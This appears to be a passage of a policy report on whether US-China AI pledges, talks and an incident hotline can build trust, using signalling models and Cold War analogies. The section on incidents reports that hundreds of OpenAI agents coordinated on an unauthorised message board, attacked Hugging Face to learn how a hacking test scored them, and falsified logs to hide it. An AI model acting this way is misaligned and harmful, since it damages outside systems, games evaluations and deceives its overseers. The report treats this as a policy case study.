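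A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. The list of signatories that akrolsmir (2026) copied on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day there were more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, but offered only to contribute to work led by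 the US government.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
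3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the essay's four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed the proposal within two days.

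President Trump played down the calls the day after the essay appeared, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". He soon called fear of AI a "hoax". On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

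The accord Trump signed with the companies placed considerable obligations on them but none on his government. The same day, he said of the competition, "You're going to have a winner and a loser", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

### Whose intentions a pledge reveals

A company's pledge can be sincere and expensive and still reveal nothing about its government. In Kydd's updating formula, let r be the chance that a company under a trustworthy government would make the pledge, and q the chance that a company under an untrustworthy one would. If Anthropic would have published the same essay under either, r and q are equal and cancel out:

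pr / (pr + (1−p)r) = p

Beijing's belief that Washington is trustworthy stays at 0.3. The formula does not include the pledge's cost to Anthropic. That cost helps an observer judge Anthropic's sincerity, which is a separate question from Washington's trustworthiness.

The government's response, by contrast, could change how far Beijing trusts it. Suppose a trustworthy government would back a call from its companies to slow down half the time, and an untrustworthy one only a tenth of the time. Beijing's estimate of the probability that Washington is trustworthy would then rise from 0.3 to 0.68 if Washington backed the call, and fall to 0.19 if it did not. Before July 2026, American silence about slowing down meant little, because few people expected the government to speak. Once the companies had asked for its help, silence amounted to a refusal. American companies may therefore have unintentionally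 made their government look less trustworthy.

But a trustworthy government might also have refused, because it feared falling behind China or suspected that the companies wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors. If a trustworthy government would back the call just two times in ten, Washington's refusal should lower Beijing's belief that Washington is trustworthy only to 0.28.

Trump's remarks are better evidence than anything Amodei wrote, though still not strong. They describe a contest with one winner and probably no second place, which is how an untrustworthy state in Kydd's model would see the rivalry. But presidents say such things to voters whatever they intend. If a trustworthy president would talk this way 60% of the time and an untrustworthy one 90% of the time, belief that the president is trustworthy should fall from 0.3 to 0.22.

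A government can also make a pledge informative by turning it into law. If Washington had required every American laboratory to admit outside evaluators, including laboratories that work for its armed forces, Beijing would have had some evidence that Washington did not plan to use AI against China. A government with such plans would not want outsiders watching its suppliers. By contrast, the American government can rarely stop a company from publishing an essay, so Beijing learns almost nothing about the government's intentions when one appears.

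### What Beijing heard

When a reporter asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. The state-run Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports both replies and quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to computing power.

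In June, Anthropic had warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors. Commentators at Fudan University in Shanghai took its report as a call for laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. The Fudan commentators suspected that the company was courting investors, whereas the Global Times saw it as helping to contain China. Either reading gives Beijing a reason to discount what Anthropic says.

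Suspicion about AI companies' financial motives also exists outside China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell its shares.

The complaint about containment also has a basis in what Amodei wrote. He said a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also backed limits on chip sales to China and measures against the theft and distillation of American models. A leader that slows down only as far as its lead allows, while trying to cut off its rival's supplies, runs little risk of being exploited. A hostile United States could accept those terms, so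 they are not a costly signal from Washington even if they would cost Anthropic a lot of revenue.

Amodei sets these conditions because he fears that a slower United States might be overtaken. An article in The New Indian Express examines this fear using a formal model of an AI race from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version of the race, called Trust, both sides would rather pause but each worries that the other will not, much as in Kydd's game. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The article's writer thinks that Amodei assumes Subversion. In the model, though, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, and cutting its chip supply does not end it. If that is right, the warnings in Amodei's essay would do more to restrain China than the export controls he also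 wants.

### The dropped pledge and the June order

Less than seven months before the essay, Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction. In February 2026 it removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. No American official is known to have asked for the change, so Beijing could learn little from it about Washington, but it did learn that an AI company may drop a promise under competitive pressure.

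In June Anthropic suspended foreign access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on the orders of the Commerce Department. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the department told Anthropic late on a Friday to cut off all foreign nationals, and cited national security concerns that it did not define. Nolan reports that the suspension lasted several weeks. An observer who saw only the suspension might have attributed it to the company's caution or to hostility towards foreigners.

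The order was a state's act, so r and q could differ, but it is hard to read as a message to China. It also applied to British and Japanese users, and Anthropic was not selling its models in China. It was better evidence of how quickly Washington could control a laboratory's product when it wanted to. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why a government that could do this in an afternoon did nothing about the pace of development. Part of the answer is that the department has long had powers over exports, but a limit on training inside the United States would probably need a new law.

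The Pentagon's response to Anthropic's restraint is more troubling for trust. It named the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter against such pressure. Their employers were reportedly negotiating at the time to take on the work Anthropic had rejected. A government may punish a supplier simply because it thinks generals should decide how to use what they buy. But a government that wanted autonomous weapons for use against China would have been more likely to punish one, so Beijing had some reason to trust the United States less.

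Washington has also made itself less dependent on any one company's scruples. Commentators at Fudan University pointed to a national security memorandum that directs American agencies to bring in models from several vendors quickly. If a military's only supplier refused a given use half the time, the military would be blocked half the time. If it had five interchangeable suppliers, each refusing half the time and deciding independently, all five would refuse only about 3 per cent of the time. A rival that saw one company refuse would therefore learn very little about what the armed forces would do.

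Even Anthropic's refusals were partial. The same CFR article mentions a report that the company had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. A Chinese analyst would have had to reconcile this with the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic and Amodei's appeal for a slower race, both in the same year.

### How CSET's analysis has held up

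CSET was right that a company's interests can diverge from its government's, and 2026 provided a clearer example than any available in 2023. The idea of pairing company and government messages held up less well. When American companies and the White House acted together on 29 September, their message was that the companies would look after safety and the country would win. They made no promise of American restraint and no promise that China could check.

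| Kind of cost | Example from American companies | What it shows about the company | What it shows about Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall short, then withdraws the promise | Its commitments bend to competition | Almost nothing |
| Sunk costs | OpenAI pauses training after its agents' break-ins | It took the incident seriously | Almost nothing |
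| Continuing costs | Anthropic brings in outside evaluators | It will accept lasting scrutiny | Nothing until a law requires it of others |
| Costs that may be repaid | Companies study the inner workings of their models | Little, since the work can also improve the product | Nothing |

Tying hands is supposed to work as a signal because backing down hurts the sender. Anthropic backed down in February, yet by September Karpf described it as the company that was winning. Any harm it suffered is hard to see, and competitors who noticed will expect to suffer little for breaking their own promises.

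A government's promises can be as easy to drop as a company's. CSET's *Costly signaling* (December 2023) announced an article by Owen Daniels that argued for clear signals in AI policy and discussed the Biden executive order that Trump later revoked.

### Chinese companies, seen from Washington

Chinese companies have made safety promises too. Zhipu, a Beijing laboratory, was the only mainland Chinese company among the sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed similar commitments through an industry alliance with ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They promised to test their models for dangers and maintain teams to do so. As with the White House Accord, a government backed the promises but did not enforce them, so the lack of enforcement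 is as much a reason to doubt the accord as to doubt the Chinese commitments.

Many Americans see Chinese AI companies as extensions of the state. An Anthropic policy paper about two scenarios for 2028 describes Chinese laboratories as "under the jurisdiction and control of the Chinese Communist Party". There is good reason for this view, since Chinese law has required organisations to support state intelligence work since 2017. But a government can have the power to command a company without writing all its announcements, as the Commerce Department's relations with Anthropic show.

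How much Washington should infer from a Chinese AI company's restraint depends on whether Beijing ordered it. Suppose American officials put the probability that Beijing is trustworthy at 0.3, and a Chinese laboratory then accepts an expensive limit on its models. If a trustworthy Beijing would always order such a limit and an untrustworthy one would do so one time in five, learning that Beijing ordered it should raise the probability to 0.68. If the company acted alone, and would have done so half the time under either kind of government, the probability should stay at 0.3. An official who beforehand considered it equally likely that Beijing or the company would make the decision should end up at 0.48. Better knowledge of how Chinese companies make decisions would change that official's estimate more than a second pledge would.

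An American official could also draw the wrong conclusion from a Chinese company's bad behaviour. If the company distils an American model without permission, the theft is strong evidence against Beijing only if the government directed it or protects the people responsible. Beijing makes this harder to judge by routinely defending its companies. Its Foreign Ministry condemned American guidance against Huawei's chips as "unscrupulous suppression" in May 2025 (People's Daily, *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry*, 2025), but it would have defended Huawei whether or not the company was innocent.

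Publishing a model's weights is a stronger commitment than signing a pledge, because a company cannot take the weights back. It also lets the rival's government examine the model, as American evaluators did with DeepSeek's. Beijing publicly supports the practice. The Nation's *China urges against drawing 'ideological lines' in AI development* reports that Guo said in February 2025 that China "advocates for open-source AI technology". Xi has since presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

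Companies have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. A laboratory short of chips cannot serve millions of users itself, and one that is behind can win customers by giving away what its rivals sell. Chinese companies would probably publish weights whether their government was peaceful or hostile. Releasing weights also alarms some of the people it might reassure. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter supporting open-weight models in the summer of 2026. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position, in which Amodei warned of misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks but denied that the company had ever sought a ban.

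Washington would learn more if Beijing intervened. If Beijing ordered a company to withhold a model because it could help someone make a pathogen, that would show that Chinese leaders took a shared danger seriously enough to hurt one of their own companies. Washington would also learn something if Beijing let Chinese laboratories keep publishing their best models after overtaking the Americans, since a laboratory gives away much less by publishing when it is behind.

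### Contractors and scientists in the Cold War

Soviet and American weapons makers sent few signals of their own. Soviet design bureaus belonged to the state, and American contractors had one main customer for their missiles. Contractors did lobby for bigger programmes, and Eisenhower warned of their influence in 1961, but a missile manufacturer could not have offered to slow the arms race, because it did not decide how many missiles to build. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that AI companies, by contrast, may undervalue national interests as they compete.

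Cold War scientists are a closer parallel to the employees who signed the July statement. American and Soviet scientists discussed arms control at the Pugwash conferences from 1957. The Americans could speak for themselves, but the Soviet participants needed their government's permission to attend, which made their views more useful as a clue to what Moscow would tolerate.

A state can turn such private contact into evidence about itself. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The group had no authority to speak for the Reagan administration, which was sceptical of a test ban, so Moscow learned nothing about Washington from its offer. But Washington could learn something from the Soviet leaders' decision to let foreigners install monitoring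 equipment near one of their most secret sites. The Chinese or American government would send a comparable signal by letting the other country's scientists evaluate its companies' models, whichever private group had proposed it.

### Warnings and laws

A company may know more than either government about how dangerous its models are. Its statements can therefore lower the level of trust needed for cooperation, even when they are no evidence of its government's intentions. In the payoffs given earlier, a trustworthy state gets 3 from exploiting its rival. If both governments came to believe that the winner of a reckless race would probably lose control of its own systems, that payoff might fall to 2, and the trust threshold would fall from 0.67 to 0.5. For an untrustworthy state, the payoff for exploitation would likewise fall from 4 to 3, no better than mutual cooperation.

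Beijing has to believe AI companies' warnings, and it will find admissions easier to believe than forecasts. A forecast that AI will soon be enormously powerful can help a company sell shares, but a company gains much less by reporting that its own software broke into strangers' computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says Anthropic has now reported four such cases. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents, and Chinese companies could add to the evidence by publishing theirs. Beijing appears to share the concern, since the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, although his ministry may have threats to the party in mind as much as runaway software.

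At the end of November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He also proposed legislation, which a company cannot enact by itself, to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators and to limit how fast AI could improve itself. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and wanted to keep the export controls. If Congress passed such a law, Beijing would have its first real evidence from this episode about American policy, although the export controls would still send the opposite signal.

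IFP, the Washington think tank that estimated China's stock of chips, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. This would not need Congress. It would act on the request in the employees' statement, and the American officials involved would be speaking for their government.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate. Beijing could learn far more from a pause that the government imposed on all US laboratories than from Anthropic's promises, because a government bent on winning would be very reluctant to order one. Lifland would resume development if Beijing seemed determined to race anyway. That makes the pause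 safer to try but less reassuring, because Beijing would know that Washington could end it at any time.

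## Official AI talks from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

In official talks, Washington or Beijing could send the signals that companies cannot. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. By December 2026 the two governments had published one sentence about nuclear weapons, agreed to set up an emergency line, and reached an understanding on military AI that neither had put in writing.

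### Geneva and Lima

At a summit in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. On 14 May 2024 officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's Foreign Ministry in Geneva. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. Neither side made concessions, and they issued no joint statement. Attending was not evidence of good intentions, because a hostile government would have sent a delegation just as readily, if only to hear what worried the other side. That August the two governments agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time, but none took place before Biden left office.

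On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment, and in May an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

Outsiders could not check the promise, because satellites can photograph a missile base but not a chain of command. A hostile government would also have had little reason to refuse, since a leader who plans to threaten others with nuclear weapons wants to decide for himself when to fire them. A state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders does give something up by making the promise. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to prepare for such an attack. Once Soviet leaders switched it on, it could pass launch authority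 to a few officers in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command. China has far fewer warheads than the United States and might have wanted a similar system with less human involvement. Its agreement in Lima is therefore better evidence of how secure it feels than of how it would treat a rival.

### One dialogue with two names

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Xi visited Washington in September. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* credits the two summits with an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, as well as trade terms. Better communication did not limit what either country could build, and a hostile government would have offered it too.

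The practical arrangements came in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI in New York, on the weekend before Xi's visit, with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade talks with the United States. China's Commerce Ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Tariff negotiators led this dialogue, whereas diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks.

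One clear benefit of the change is that Bessent and He already meet often. But it also lets either side hold back cooperation on AI safety to win concessions on soybeans or magnets. Beijing has used talks this way before. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington and cancelled several military ones. If the trade truce lapses in January 2027, the AI dialogue could stop as well.

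At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Xi's request is weak evidence of good intentions, because a country that is behind gains from a rule that slows both sides, whether or not it is hostile. The same request from the country in the lead would have been far stronger evidence.

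The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to notify each other of incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, by the American account, both sides had agreed to use the new name. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence", and Chinese state media were still using the old name in November. Beijing may have agreed only that Washington could use the new name. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that an American account may credit Beijing with accepting more than Beijing says it did.

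Both accounts describe the same two steps, a dialogue and an incident channel. Joining the channel required little of either side, and even a hostile government would have joined, because it could receive its rival's warnings without reporting its own accidents. Using the channel could provide evidence of good faith, especially if a government admits to an accident its rival had not noticed.

### The understanding at Shenzhen

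On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Three days later, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked for more cooperation on AI and for technology to be treated less as a security matter (VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026)).

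Exchanging test methods would be riskier than talking, because a method reveals what the tester can and cannot detect. A hostile government could collect its rival's methods and hand over outdated ones in return. Washington could partly check for this by running a Chinese test on an open-weight Chinese model and comparing the results with those Beijing reported, but Beijing could seldom do the same with closed American models.

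Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention its military use. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The presidents probably agreed on something general, and the more specific wording may be Bessent's.

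The leaders did put a promise in writing that same day. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", the words Reagan and Gorbachev used in Geneva in 1985. Writing them down does not make them binding. Russia and four other nuclear powers repeated them in January 2022, and the next month Russia invaded Ukraine and hinted at using nuclear weapons. But a written text at least makes clear what the parties promised, while Bessent's wording does not. A drone that picks its own target would break a rule about "any military decisions" but might not break one about "major military actions".

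Under the looser wording, neither government would have to change much, and even one that meant to rely heavily on autonomous weapons could have accepted the Shenzhen understanding without altering its plans. Since 2012 Pentagon policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. In February 2026 both governments declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI that 35 countries supported at a conference in Spain. On 30 September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

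Outsiders also could not easily tell whether a government was keeping the commitment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target is still involved in the decision, and the damage from the strike would not show whether he had thought about it for ten seconds or an hour.

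A law would be better evidence than an interview. Frudd mentions two bills by Senator Mark Kelly to protect human accountability and judgement in the US military's use of AI, neither of which Congress has passed. If Trump backed them, he would publicly give up some freedom of action, which a president who planned to hand military decisions to machines would be less willing to do.

American and Chinese military officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review safety at sea and in the air. The Chinese Defence Ministry's summary in Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) does not mention AI.

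United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported beforehand that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date for the AI dialogue's promised round. It is unclear whether the delegations met then, or whether they counted the conversation in Shenzhen as that round. Public announcements since Shenzhen have mostly concerned tariffs, minerals and chips. In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relations, which could put the understanding in writing.

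### What the 1963 hotline could do

Several commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The original was a pair of teletype machines. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August.

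The hotline was cheap and exposed almost nothing. Both governments used a commercially available cipher machine with random key tapes that were destroyed after one use, so neither had to reveal its secret codes. Even a hostile government would have wanted the line, because it too would have wanted to avoid starting a nuclear war by mistake. The hotline was therefore no evidence of goodwill, but it could still be useful.

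The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and American carriers launched aircraft to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why. The Soviets could check his message because their ships were following the American fleet. Johnson also knew what the aircraft were doing, because he commanded them.

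Later agreements dealt with accidents more directly. In 1971 the two governments promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The explosion at the Chernobyl power station in April 1986 was a harder case because the technology was civilian. Moscow announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected the radiation. In September 1986 the United States, the Soviet Union and China signed a convention requiring early warning of such accidents.

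| Agreement | What each side reports | Who controls the source | How a hidden accident might come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Whatever the leaders choose | Armed forces | Radar, ships and spies |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Accidents with nuclear weapons | Armed forces | Radar and sensors for nuclear explosions |
| Early notification convention, 1986 | Nuclear accidents that could spread radiation abroad | The state or a regulated operator | Radiation monitors in other countries |
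| AI incident channel, 2026 | Serious AI incidents, not yet defined | Mostly private companies | Victims who notice a break-in but may not know whose AI did it |

### When the accident begins inside a company

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share AI models, illustrates the last row. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on a board that the company had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI's hacking test scored them. According to VOA, they also falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

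The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI found only on the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible. For a week after the attack, OpenAI could not have told the American government about its agents' role, and the government could not have told anyone else. Chinese companies also publish their models on Hugging Face. If the agents had damaged those models or broken into a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have spent that week looking for an attacker and would probably have suspected American intelligence.

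Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, told VOA that both governments first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They must then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or less when lives are in immediate danger. Reports under the 15-day limit go to a state office. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, generally give network operators four hours to report a serious case. The rules were written mainly for incidents on an operator's own network, so a laboratory whose agent had broken into another organization's network might not think they applied.

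These domestic rules affect how much a government can learn from a message on the channel. Suppose a Chinese hospital's network fails, and Beijing considers an escaped American AI agent and a deliberate American attack equally likely causes. Suppose also that Washington always warns Beijing of an escape if it learns of it in time, and that it sends a false warning in one of every ten attacks. If American companies report escapes so quickly that Washington always learns in time, a warning should raise Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident from 0.5 to 0.91, and silence should rule an accident out. If Washington learns in time for only three of every ten escapes, a warning should raise the estimate to 0.75, and silence should lower it only to 0.44.

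A government that adopts faster reporting can no longer explain its silence by saying that it did not know. A government with something to hide would therefore prefer slow rules, so adopting fast ones would be mild evidence of good faith. Like a rule against helping anyone make a biological weapon, fast reporting would protect a country even if its rival did nothing, so a wary government could safely adopt it first.

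The two governments have not said publicly what would trigger a message. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents better because a government that ordered an attack will not report it. Both governments might still share information about criminals.

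Officials could also use the line mainly to accuse each other. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack "that you see" came from foreign models, mostly Chinese ones. But in the year's best-documented case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the hackers Anthropic reported in 2025 used Claude. If American officials share Bessent's assumption, they will be slow to look for the cause of an incident in an American laboratory.

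### Whether rivals need trust to cooperate

People who follow the talks disagree about what they are for. Some expect them to build trust in stages. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Similarly, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought the two sides could settle farm trade more easily than AI and chips, and build "more mutual trust" by doing so. This approach is close to Osgood's advice to begin with small steps.

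The record so far gives little support to the idea that these talks build trust. Geneva had no second round, and the September 2026 meeting had to start again with different officials. A hostile government could have held these meetings as easily as a friendly one, so holding more of them would not help. Trump and Xi seem to get along, and Wheeler would count that in the talks' favour. In Shenzhen Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and an understanding that rests on two men's memory of a conversation may not last once they leave office.

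Talks could still improve the estimates that trust depends on. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET thinks the most realistic goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks of advanced AI and what each can do about them at home. Such a discussion would help American officials judge how far a Chinese company's conduct reflects its government's wishes.

Bessent, by contrast, thinks the two countries can reduce shared risks while they compete and without illusions about each other. He told CNBC that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". This view has a respectable theoretical basis in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that cooperation depends less on trust than on whether the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other.

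The payoffs given earlier can show when he is right. Take two untrustworthy states, each of which gets 4 from exploiting the other, 3 from mutual cooperation and 2 from mutual defection. They cooperate until one catches the other cheating, and never again after that. Let w be the chance, after each round, that there will be another, and let c be the chance that a cheat is caught. Cheating once gains 1. Being caught costs 1 in every later round, and the average number of later rounds is w/(1−w). Cheating therefore does not pay if

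cw / (1−w) ≥ 1, or w ≥ 1 / (1+c)

If cheating is always caught, two states that would each like to exploit the other will cooperate as long as the chance of another round is at least 0.5. If cheating is caught one time in four, that chance must be at least 0.8, and if it is caught one time in ten, at least 0.91.

An agreement on human control of nuclear launches hardly needs this kind of enforcement, because neither side gains from letting a machine start a nuclear war. Bessent is right about that case, as he would have been about the hotline. On the battlefield, however, human control slows decisions. Liao says the Chinese armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than an opponent, and an army that keeps officers in control could lose to one that does not. Each side then has a reason to cheat, and cheating would be very hard to detect. After the summit Trump also repeated that whoever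 wins in AI wins. If he believes one side will soon win outright, he should set w quite low, and the theory predicts cooperation will fail.

The incident channel falls between these cases. Both sides gain if a warning prevents a wrong accusation, but a warning may also reveal a weakness or embarrass a company. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tension is high, if the two sides can protect sensitive information. China's conduct on older lines gives some reason for doubt. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A line can work without trust, but only if the other government is willing to answer, and it may prefer to keep its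 rival uncertain as a form of pressure.

The third position is that talks favour China because it would cheat. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and the former congressman Mike Gallagher came close to this view in *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), though they were not writing specifically about AI talks. They accused the Biden administration of valuing a short-term thaw with Beijing over winning the competition, and compared its policy to the détente of the 1970s. The 2015 hacking pledge supports their suspicion, since theft by hacking fell for a time and then resumed.

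The AI talks have not noticeably softened American policy. Washington widened its chip controls two weeks after the Lima meeting and issued the rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Even so, he told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. The more likely danger is that Beijing will use the AI dialogue to bargain for chips, which is easier now that trade officials run it.

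Pottinger and Gallagher would have a stronger argument if a promise were harder to check in one country than in the other. American reporters, members of Congress and company employees often expose what the Pentagon does, while Chinese citizens have far less chance to expose what their army does. Suppose a breach of the military understanding would come to light half the time in the United States and one time in ten in China, and the chance of another round is 0.8. By the formula above, Washington would keep the promise and Beijing would break it, even if the two governments were equally hostile. Goodwill and further summits would not change that unless Beijing agreed to something that made a Chinese breach easier to detect, which the talks have not yet covered.

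## Proposals to halt superintelligence and the trust they would need

Detecting cheating matters less when neither side would gain by it. Some researchers think this would be true of a promise by the United States and China not to build superintelligence, which the two countries have never made. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, define superintelligence as an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. (Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Nobody has built such a system or knows whether it can be built. The worry is that its makers could lose control of it, which would harm the state that built it first along with everyone else.

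### Why winning might also be losing

Supporters of a race to superintelligence assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, enough to disarm even a nuclear power, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they make a race disastrous.

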